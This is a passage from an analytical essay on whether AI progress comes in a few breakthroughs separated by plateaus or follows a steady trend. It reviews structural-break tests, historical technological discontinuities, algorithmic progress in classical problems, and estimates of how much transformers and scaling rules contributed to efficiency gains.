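3. Find out how much improvement chance alone would produce. Take the errors from the single line, flip their signs at random, add them back to the line, and search this artificial series for a break. Do this several hundred times.
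4. If the real improvement beats nearly all the artificial ones, accept the break and look for another within each segment. Stop when the next break fails the test, or after five.

A quicker method is to charge for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\left(\frac{\text{SSR}}{n}\right) + p \ln n,$$

where $n$ is now the number of observations, SSR is the sum of squared errors and $p$ is the number of parameters. The model with the lowest BIC wins. Boldea and Hall describe a stricter version that charges three times as much for a break date as for an ordinary coefficient. A second line adds two coefficients and one break date, so it costs $5 \ln n$. With 40 observations, the break has to reduce the squared error by 37% to pay for itself, and with 15 it has to reduce it by 59%. The minimum segment length matters too. Estima, which makes econometrics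 software, warns that if segments can be very short, the BIC may keep falling as breaks are added, and the procedure picks out outliers.

Both methods can mistake a smooth curve for a break, because they compare several straight lines with only one. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that if the true trend is quadratic, for example, the test becomes almost certain to report a break as the data accumulate. AI Impacts found a similar problem in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. The tonnage made 11 jumps of more than ten years' progress when measured against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a hyperbolic trend, whose growth rate keeps rising. A fair test therefore includes a smooth curve among the candidate trends.

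Even a simple test can raise many false alarms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a trend with one break to the abilities of leading AI models and found that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. When they tried their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using the method only to flag cases for further study.

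Whether a test finds a break can also depend on the measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used two measures to score how well the same AI models design machine-learning experiments. The first compared how much compute a model and a human expert needed to reach the same result. It showed a clear break in December 2025 (p < 0.001), after which the models' relative efficiency doubled every 3 months instead of every 14. The second compared the quality of the final results, and showed no significant break (p = 0.12) and a steady doubling time of 14.6 months. One possible reason for the difference is that results usually improve slowly late in a project, so a slightly better method can save many hours of compute.

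### Six traps

People who already know which ideas succeeded may choose breakthroughs to fit a story. Alexander's list of AI landmarks has a 43-year gap between 1967 and 2010, but adding the mid-1980s work he leaves out splits that gap into two of roughly 19 and 24 years. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats the frequency of jumps it found as a loose upper bound. A better study would set a rule in advance for what to include, such as every change between a 2017 training recipe and a 2025 one, and check whether other reasonable rules lead to the same result.

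Benchmarks can hide progress at both the bottom and the top of their scale. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit a year and its score follows an S-curve. The score might go from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, which looks like a breakthrough between two plateaus although ability rose steadily. Ho and colleagues avoid this by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, so that easy tests separate the weak models and hard tests separate the strong ones. But their scale describes each model with a single number, so it can miss a jump in one skill.

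Release dates can make steady progress look like a series of jumps. If a laboratory's methods improve by 5% a month and it releases one model a year, outsiders see a single 80% jump each year. AI Impacts corrects for this by subtracting the time since the last data point. Suppose a metric was at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now at 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. By the same rule, the laboratory's yearly jump counts as zero. Experiment dates are better than release dates when researchers can get them. The break that Jaffe and Sherburn found falls on the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, but the work behind that model was done earlier.

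Plateaus in algorithmic progress are hard to see in data on past models because developers adopt new algorithms while they increase compute. Training models with old and new algorithms on equal compute would separate the two effects, but outsiders can't do this with secret commercial models. Ho and colleagues instead looked at Meta's LLaMA models, which come in families that share a training recipe but differ in size. They used differences within a family to estimate the effect of compute alone and attributed the remaining progress to algorithms. Their central estimate is that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given performance about sixfold each year, but depending on the family, the plausible range runs from no reduction to 50-fold. That is much too imprecise to detect a plateau lasting a few years.

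Overlapping steps can add up to a smooth curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models AI capability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. In the simplest version of the model, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the number of technologies that haven't levelled off. If there are ten, growth slows by only a tenth when the first one levels off, which would be hard to notice in noisy data.

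Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to 15 leading models tested by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete. The curve was steepest in June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. However, they judged the fit on the same 15 models they used to make it, and they accept that the data alone can't rule out continued exponential growth. A stronger study would estimate each technology's contribution separately and use the results to predict how models that don't exist yet will perform.

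Finally, laboratories don't publish everything they discover, but a study can at least calculate how much the missing innovations might matter. Suppose the four innovations in the earlier example account for a 64-fold gain, but the measured total is 1,000-fold, which leaves a factor of about 16 unexplained. If that factor came from many small changes, the eightfold innovation is still the largest and supplies 30% of the total log gain. If it came from one secret breakthrough, that breakthrough is the largest and supplies 40%. Reporting both figures is more honest than assuming the published list is complete.

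### Which results would favour which view

| What researchers measure | Result that favours plateaus | Result that favours a steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total log gain from the largest innovations | Two or three supply most of it | Dozens contribute, and none supplies more than a few per cent |
| Average excess over a rising cutoff | It grows | It stays level or shrinks |
| Length of the waits between breakthroughs | Methods run out of gains long before a replacement arrives | Replacements arrive while the old method is still improving |
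| Pattern of the waits | Clusters with long gaps between them | Nothing beyond random arrivals, after allowing for changes in research effort |
| Old method's error in very large training runs | It levels off while the new method's error keeps falling | It keeps following the curve fitted to smaller runs |
| Algorithmic progress at fixed compute | Separate segments, some nearly flat, beat both a single line and a smooth curve | A single line or a smooth curve fits about as well |

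## What do other technologies and classical algorithms show?

AI's own record is too short to show how often large jumps happen, so researchers have looked for them in older technologies. The largest collection comes from AI Impacts, which measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) summarizes its results for 37 trends, such as the height of the tallest buildings and the power of explosives. Ten events each clearly produced more than a hundred years of progress at once, and five more clearly produced between ten and a hundred years.

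### Ten jumps in 37 trends

The group decided whether past progress in each trend looked linear or exponential and compared every new record with that trend. Grace then judged whether the old trend was regular enough for the new record to stand out. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the estimated trend, but she did not count them because the earlier data were too unclear.

The ten large jumps are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor.

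Nuclear weapons are the most striking case. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, that figure rose from 0.5 to 2, or one doubling every 500 years. In 1945, the first atomic bombs reached about 4,500. That increase is about 11 doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts, using the detailed data, estimates about 7,000 years.

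Grace lists several features that might explain the jump. The bomb drew on a newly discovered source of energy, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so no weak early version could work. By the time physicists realised that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building on a huge scale, and the project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. This is rather like the path Yudkowsky expects for AI, in which a method does little until its last part is in place. But it isn't clear that the first bombs delivered more explosive power per dollar than earlier explosives, so even this jump might disappear on that measure.

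Penicillin is a famous invention that caused no such jump. Doctors began using it widely against syphilis in the 1940s. AI Impacts examined US syphilis deaths from 1916 to 2015 and found no point at which progress jumped even ten years ahead of the earlier trend. One likely reason is that syphilis often kills decades after infection, so even a perfect cure reduces deaths slowly. Cases fell steeply after 1941, but also without a jump of that size. AI Impacts looked briefly at the effectiveness and cost of treatment too and saw no large jump in either, though it didn't study them closely enough to be confident.

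Some breakthroughs changed the speed of a trend as well as its level. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record for that temperature rose by 0.41 kelvins a year until physicists discovered a new family of ceramic superconductors in 1986. The first of these was 26 years ahead of the trend, and the second, a year later, was 140 years ahead. From then on, the record rose by 5.7 kelvins a year.

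Other jumps were immediately followed by a plateau. Egyptian builders raised the height record to 146.5 metres with five successive pyramids in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and roughly 40 years passed before anyone built a larger one. The ship never filled its cargo holds, so shipbuilders may not have built larger ones because they lacked customers rather than ideas.

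About a third of the trends contained at least one clear jump of more than a century. That share is an upper bound for technology in general, because the group started from inventions that people thought might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. If 20 of 1,000 trends contained a jump, and people remembered all 20 but only 40 of the others, a third of the sampled trends would contain a jump, although the true rate would be 2%. The group may also have missed jumps in trends it covered for only a short period, which would make the share too low, but this probably matters less. Even in a sample that favours trends with jumps, only 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps of more than a century.

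### How a metric can create or hide a jump

In 1919, two British airmen, Alcock and Brown, flew across the Atlantic about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. For military cargo, that was 351 years of progress in crossing speed. But aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, and they couldn't set an Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. With enough range, the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, at its top speed of 30 miles per hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Airspeed records show no jump of more than ten years' progress until 1956.

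The intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold in 1957, and Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the result. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first rockets with enough range were bound to raise the speed record by hundreds of years' worth of progress. Forecasters might likewise foresee a jump in the number of entire jobs AI can do if they tracked the underlying skills and knew how good each had to be.

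A jump can also depend on small details of the metric. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a 140-character message 2,085 years ahead of its trend. But the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The choice of trend line matters just as much. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes grew exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they followed the accelerating curve that fits the Royal Navy's largest ships.

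Some records reflect changes in demand more than changes in ability. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time, but that nobody wanted one until the German army set out to frighten people in Paris from 75 miles away.

### Steps and waits

Plateaus are easier to see in studies that follow one technology year by year. In 2005, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis collected the performance records of 14 technologies in four markets. They found that performance improved in irregular steps, often separated by long periods without any improvement, rather than along the single S-curve that was commonly assumed.

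Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, extended this work to 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, car batteries and computer storage. In their "Step And Wait" model, performance stays constant for a random time and then rises by a random amount. Each technology has its own typical wait and step, which the model estimates partly from that technology's history and partly from the histories of the others. The table shows some of their estimates, converted from logarithms to ordinary ratios.

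| Technology | Typical improvement per step | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 12% | 20 years |
| Magnetic storage | 42% | 1.3 years |
| Inkjet printing | 2.5-fold | 2.2 years |
| Optical storage | 3.6-fold | 11 years |
| Optical fibre | 9-fold | 1.9 years |

To test Step And Wait, Sood and colleagues withheld the last five years of each record and tried to predict them. The typical error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.20 for Step And Wait, 0.27 for a logistic S-curve and 0.45 for exponential growth. But assuming that performance wouldn't change gave an error of 0.24, lower than for either smooth curve. Step And Wait did much better only when the researchers added information such as a technology's age and its number of rivals. Its error then fell to 0.13, compared with 0.30 or more for the other models.

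Progress looks somewhat more step-like in the data than it was, because Sood and colleagues counted only products on sale and assumed that nothing improved between one record-setting product and the next. Product launches, like AI model releases, can make steady progress look like a series of steps.

They also found that technologies with more rivals improved in smaller steps, after longer waits. The smaller steps fit Christiano's expectation that crowded fields progress smoothly, but the longer waits do not. However, the study counted competing technologies rather than the people working on them. If five rival technologies divide the same money and researchers, each one is less crowded.

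### Chess programs and problem solvers

Algorithms resemble machine learning more closely than ships or lamps do. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) examined how much of the progress on several computing problems came from better software rather than faster hardware. The table gives her results for games, factoring, optimisation and satisfiability. Optimisation means finding the best plan under given constraints, which is harder when some quantities, such as the number of lorries, must be whole numbers. Satisfiability means finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions.

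| Problem | Progress | Part due to algorithms | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year | About half | Smooth for decades, then a jump in 2008 |
| Go | About one stone of handicap a year | About half | Fairly steady over several years |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear | Fairly steady over several years |
| Linear optimisation | About 5-million-fold speedup by 2004 | About half | Little algorithmic gain from 2004 to about 2011 |
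| Whole-number optimisation | Speed doubles each year | Nearly all | Some software versions gain over five times as much as others |
| Satisfiability | Solving time falls 19% a year | Most | Very uneven between problems |

Overall, Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as hardware, mostly through incremental improvements that looked fairly smooth from year to year. This fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. Linear optimisation looks more like a plateau, since algorithms brought a 3,300-fold speedup and then hardly improved for several years.

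The chess jump came with the program Deep Rybka 3, and the leading ratings barely moved in the following five years. One rating list exaggerates the jump because its organisers switched to faster computers at the same time, which added about 120 points to the average program's rating. But two other lists with unchanged hardware also show a jump. The jump was still small by AI Impacts' standard, because at 50 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden gain of 500 points. In a later study, the group found no jump of that size between 1984 and 2018.

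Progress in Go was less smooth. In a yearly contest against strong young players, programs cut the handicap they needed from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but made no progress during another three-year period. All these results are from before AlphaGo, when individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most Go programs.

Progress on satisfiability problems shows how a moderate average can hide abrupt changes. One problem took about 1,800 seconds to solve in 1994 and a tenth of a second in 1996, while a leading program still could not solve another in 2008. An expert had chosen these examples to illustrate fast progress. Across 189 industrial and handmade problems that competition organisers had chosen for other reasons, the average improvement was only 19% a year. Michaud and colleagues proposed a similar pattern for language models, in which each skill arrives suddenly while average performance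 improves smoothly.

### Textbook algorithms

Exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct answer, show a different pattern. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected these algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and grouped them by the problem they solve into 113 families. They counted an improvement only when a new algorithm lowered the *time complexity*, which is how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the input.

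Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Those rapid gains usually came when someone replaced an exponential algorithm, which becomes impractically slow on even modest inputs, with one whose running time grows much more slowly. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Even if the families with little progress had none, the others would have averaged fewer than three. Sherry and Thompson describe the improvements as large but infrequent, unlike the smooth progress of hardware.

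A simple example shows why the gain depends on the size of the problem. Bubble sort puts a list in order by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items, which takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ items. Merge sort divides the list in half again and again, then merges the sorted pieces, and takes on the order of $n \log_2 n$ steps. Ignoring constant factors, the gain from switching is

$$\frac{n^2}{n \log_2 n} = \frac{n}{\log_2 n}.$$

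| Items | Steps at $n^2$ | Steps at $n \log_2 n$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | About 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | About 20 million | 50,000-fold |

On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, either method sorts 1,000 items in a thousandth of a second or less. To sort a million items, the old method takes about 17 minutes and the new one takes a fiftieth of a second. The measured gain would keep growing as users moved to larger lists, without any new invention, as with scale-dependent innovations in machine learning.

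Constant factors can matter too. If each step of the new method took 50 times as long, the gain would be only twofold for 1,000 items, though still about 1,000-fold for a million. For lists shorter than about 440 items, the new method would be slower. Some fast methods for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) have such large constants that nobody uses them. But Sherry and Thompson counted the actual steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of their families and found that constants usually make little difference to the total gain.

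Algorithms were also more likely to improve faster than hardware on larger problems. With 1,000 data points, only 18% of algorithm families did so. The share rose to 30% with a million and 43% with a billion. The median family improved by 6%, 15% and 28% a year at these three sizes, and it would match hardware's rate of improvement only at about a trillion data points.

Some plateaus are permanent because no better algorithm is possible. One textbook problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list with the largest sum. Between 1977 and 1982, researchers reduced the work from $n^3$ steps to $n^2$, then to $n \log n$, and finally to $n$. For a list of a million numbers, this is a trillion-fold gain, as the Computing Community Consortium (2024) points out, while hardware improved about 30,000-fold in 30 years. The complexity can't be lowered further, because any correct method has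 to read every number.

Improvements take a long time even where there is room for them. An algorithm that needed $n^3$ steps had about a 1.6% chance per year of improving to $n^2$, or an average wait of about 65 years if that rate is constant. The yearly chance of improving from $n^2$ to $n$ was 0.5%. These figures include problems that may have no better solution, so they overstate the wait for problems that have one. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s, but a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that many algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, that the easy improvements were gone, or that researchers had turned to approximate methods.

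These results seem to contradict Grace's because the two studies measured different things. Sherry and Thompson counted only improvements that changed an algorithm's complexity, so their method could only show steps. The solvers Grace studied combine many techniques, and a new version can be faster because of dozens of small changes.

Recent discoveries have mostly brought modest gains at practical sizes. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise programs and automatic tests score them, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method. That saves 2%, and repeated use on matrices a million numbers wide would raise the saving to about 19%. That year, Ran Duan and colleagues also broke a long-standing speed barrier for finding the shortest routes from one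 point in a network. Their theoretical speedup grows so slowly with the size of the network that it is less than threefold for a million points, even before counting constant factors.

### How far this carries over to machine learning

Large jumps on AI Impacts' measure are harder to achieve in a fast-moving field. Explosives improved so slowly that doubling their power would have counted as a 500-year jump. If AI algorithms cut the necessary compute to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues report, a ten-year jump would have to cut it about 59,000-fold. A single idea that cut it 100-fold would be a huge breakthrough by the field's standards but would count as only about four years of progress. The rarity of large discontinuities in history is therefore decent evidence against AI suddenly leaping decades ahead, but weak evidence against breakthroughs of the size the plateau view requires.

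The history of textbook algorithms is a poor guide to the limits of AI. Computer scientists can often prove that an exact algorithm is the best possible one, but nobody has such a proof for a method of learning to write or do research. When progress in AI stops, researchers can't tell whether they have reached a limit or just haven't found the next idea. Chess programs and solvers are better comparisons because their developers, like AI developers, combine many partial methods and judge them by results, though far fewer people worked on those programs than work on AI today.

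The third difference is hardware. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* suggests that software and hardware improve at similar rates because good ideas are plentiful but most are hard to test without faster computers. If so, an algorithmic plateau may end when computers become fast enough to test an old idea properly, and growing compute would shorten the waits. Algorithms that can use many processors should also keep improving while others slow down, because chips have recently gained more from doing many operations at once than from doing each one faster.

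In 2012, an old method was ending a plateau in computer vision. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Grace quotes, wrote that year that the best software for vision and language "tends to plateau out at a level considerably below human abilities". That October, Geoffrey Hinton's team won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network that had an error of about 15%, compared with about 25% for other teams. Yann LeCun, who had developed that type of network years before, credited the win to a very efficient program for graphics chips, a large set of images and eight months of experiments.

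## Did a few breakthroughs produce most of the gains in machine learning?

AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, soon became a baseline for measuring progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a series of later image classifiers and counted how many operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019, the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would have brought an 11-fold gain.

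The estimate for language models is far larger. Ho and colleagues calculated that between 2014 and 2023, better pre-training methods improved performance by the same amount as using 22,000 times more compute would have. Both figures are totals, so they don't show whether the gains came from a few ideas or many.

### Why a trend line can't show steps

The image results at least show how much each record-setting design added.

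| Design | Total gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous best |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 4.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet | 11-fold | 2.6-fold |
| ShuffleNet, version 1 | 21-fold | 1.9-fold |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 25-fold | 1.2-fold |
| EfficientNet | 44-fold | 1.8-fold |

GoogLeNet accounts for 39% of the total gain on a log scale, and MobileNet for another 25%. The gains are fairly concentrated in these two designs, but a design can combine several ideas. Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to five things: sparser connections, shortcuts between layers, automated search for good designs, better sizing, and batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Batch normalisation alone had cut the necessary compute 14-fold in a separate test with a different accuracy target, but nobody knows how the five gains combine.

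The steps are also hard to measure precisely. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that shrinks the weight adjustments during training, the newer designs often looked two to four times as efficient, a difference as large as most of the steps. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) applied the same approach to several accuracy levels and found that the compute needed to label 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved about every three weeks.

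For language models, Ho and colleagues put calendar time into the scaling law. They replaced the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of data $D$ with "effective" quantities that grow each year:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year a model appeared, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ are rates estimated from 231 models. This formula allows only steady exponential growth, so even if one invention had produced all the progress on a single day in 2017, the fit would still return a smooth yearly rate.

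Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed at the start of various years. They found a pronounced difference only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared, but the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes in other years. They also tried versions of their model in which the exponents of the scaling law changed over time, which fitted almost as well. So we can't tell from the data whether new methods saved the same share of compute at every scale or a larger share in larger runs.

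The total gain is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the 22,000-fold figure from a yearly rate, and no two models in their data differ in efficiency by even 10,000-fold. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% range of 2 to 22 months in the later conference version of the paper. Halving every 22 months for nine years would yield a gain of only about 30-fold.

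Another problem is that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use partly according to how good their methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this distorts the trend. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from their methods to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If good methods let a laboratory use less data, the fit overestimates it. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a moderate correlation of the first kind lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and one of the second kind raised it to 93%.

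The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. Taken at face value, this gap would mean that Ho and colleagues overstated the yearly rate of progress about ninefold. Whitfill warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and that even the direction of the bias is hard to know. To avoid this bias, researchers need to run experiments in which they set the compute themselves.

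### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern choice | Alternative | Gain from the modern choice |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise signals before each layer | Normalise them after | 1.87-fold |
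| AdamW optimiser | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09-fold |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

No single change doubled efficiency, and when Gundlach and colleagues combined changes, the total gain was smaller than the separate gains implied. If gains multiplied, reverting four components at once would have raised the compute needed 3.55-fold, but it rose only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Tests that swap one part at a time can therefore exaggerate each part's contribution.

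The complete modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other studies for changes they hadn't tested: twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, threefold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brings the total to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000-fold. At this scale, the known small improvements fall far short of the reported trend.

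### An advantage that grows with scale

The missing gains could come from methods that save more compute in larger runs. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time, whereas a transformer compares all the tokens at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers, and fitted a power law to the best result at each level of compute. After they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, the fits were

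$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{early transformer}} = 74.9\,C^{-0.089}.$$

To find the gain, let the transformer use compute $C$ and let the LSTM use whatever compute $C_L$ gives it the same loss. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$\frac{C_L}{C} \propto C^{\,0.089/0.067 - 1} \approx C^{0.33}.$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. By these fits, the advantage is about 13-fold at $10^{16}$ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets. It is about 1,300-fold at their 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

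By contrast, the post-2017 refinements hardly affected the slope. The modern transformer's exponent was 0.093, compared with 0.089 for the early version, and changing the optimiser made little difference either. These refinements seem to save about the same factor of compute at every size.

Developers may not have received the full benefit of the transformer at first, because Kaplan's advice led them to train models that were too large on too little text. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan recommended making the model 5.4 times larger but using only 1.9 times as much data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate from the Chinchilla scaling law that switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP, 3.7 at their 2023 budget and about 7 at $10^{23}$ FLOP. They assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice until they learned of the Chinchilla rule,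 but acknowledge that for many models nobody knows whether this is true.

They then combined the pieces:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total log gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to a transformer scaled on Kaplan's advice | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the small refinements | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,400-fold | 100% |

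For example, the first share is $\ln 352 / \ln 3{,}400 \approx 0.72$. The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88% of the log gain, which strongly supports claim (a) of the plateau view, that a few innovations provide most of the progress.

The experiments don't support claim (b), that each method approaches a ceiling. The LSTM's loss kept falling across the whole tested range, though less steeply than the transformer's. The experiments also provide almost no evidence on claim (c), about long waits. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture, but their data contain only one such change. The Chinchilla rule came just two years after the mistake it corrected.

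### How far to trust the decomposition

The largest transformer run used roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb, so the 2023 figures extrapolate to about 65,000 times as much compute. Small errors in the exponents can therefore change the estimated gain a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of it, so the ranking of the innovations is much more certain than the total.

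The ranking could still be wrong if the LSTMs were badly tuned. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have studied how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design and checked that adding a second layer didn't help, but they accept that better settings might steepen the LSTM's curve. Their experiment may also understate the transformer's advantage, because they trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues point out that the advantage may be larger on long texts.

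Better data, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could each explain the roughly 6.5-fold gap between 3,400-fold and 22,000-fold. If small innovations explain all of it, the transformer's share of the log gain falls to 59%, and the two largest changes together account for 72%.

The gap may be wider, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000-fold gain as covering 2012–2023, whereas Ho and colleagues calculated it for 2014–2023. If compute requirements halved every eight months for the full 11 years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold, and the transformer's share would be about half. But the yearly rate may be too high, in which case the gap would shrink or disappear.

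Other estimates of the transformer's gain are much lower than 352-fold, partly because they apply to smaller training runs. Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain from other translation results in the original transformer paper. Both estimates are close to the 77-fold estimate for 2017, but neither study tested the growth after 2017.

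Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at only 7.2-fold (range 3.3 to 46), about a fifth of their total gain on a log scale. They assumed that the transformer lowered the removable loss by the same percentage at every scale. If its advantage grew with budgets, their model would have included that growth in the background trend over time, understating the transformer's contribution and overstating the trend. This is probably the main reason the two studies differ on how concentrated progress was.

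Sanderson and colleagues also tested several smaller innovations on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two changes to the transformer's attention mechanism, the part that compares tokens, made the smaller model considerably less efficient but the larger one only slightly less so. Another group of changes, which was supposed to help equally at every scale, gave a combined gain of 3.5-fold in the smaller model but only 1.8-fold in the larger. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results suggest that some improvements fade as models grow while others emerge. Adding up gains measured in small models could therefore overstate or understate the total gain in large ones.

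### Progress against which baseline?

When gains depend on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same algorithm but 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Measured against an LSTM, the developer's algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. It doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the mixture-of-experts model is twice as efficient at every scale.

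Both figures are correct. The first helps explain why today's models are so much better than LSTMs would have been, while the second is more useful for judging whether researchers are still inventing better methods. Forecasters would be confusing the two if they took the 63% to mean that next year's methods will be 63% better than this year's.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual model of progress is wrong here and sketch an extreme alternative:

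$$K = \min(A, T) \times T,$$

where $K$ is an index of capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. Suppose $T$ stays at 100. As $A$ rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000, but any further improvement in algorithms adds nothing until developers buy more compute. Real progress is surely less extreme, since some refinements do help at every size. But the example shows how a field could keep inventing better algorithms and get nothing from them.

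*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future. That seems right while compute budgets rise at their usual pace, because the old relationship between time and compute still holds. If budgets stopped rising, the historical trend would be much less informative.

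### Was AlexNet a breakthrough?

Hernandez and Brown measured progress from AlexNet onward, so their 44-fold gain leaves out whatever AlexNet contributed. They think that contribution could be large, because the first system to reach a new capability may need at least 100 times less compute than an enlarged version of an earlier system would. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so they had no older training run to compare it with. To estimate AlexNet's contribution, researchers would have to fit scaling curves to the methods of 2011 and extrapolate them.

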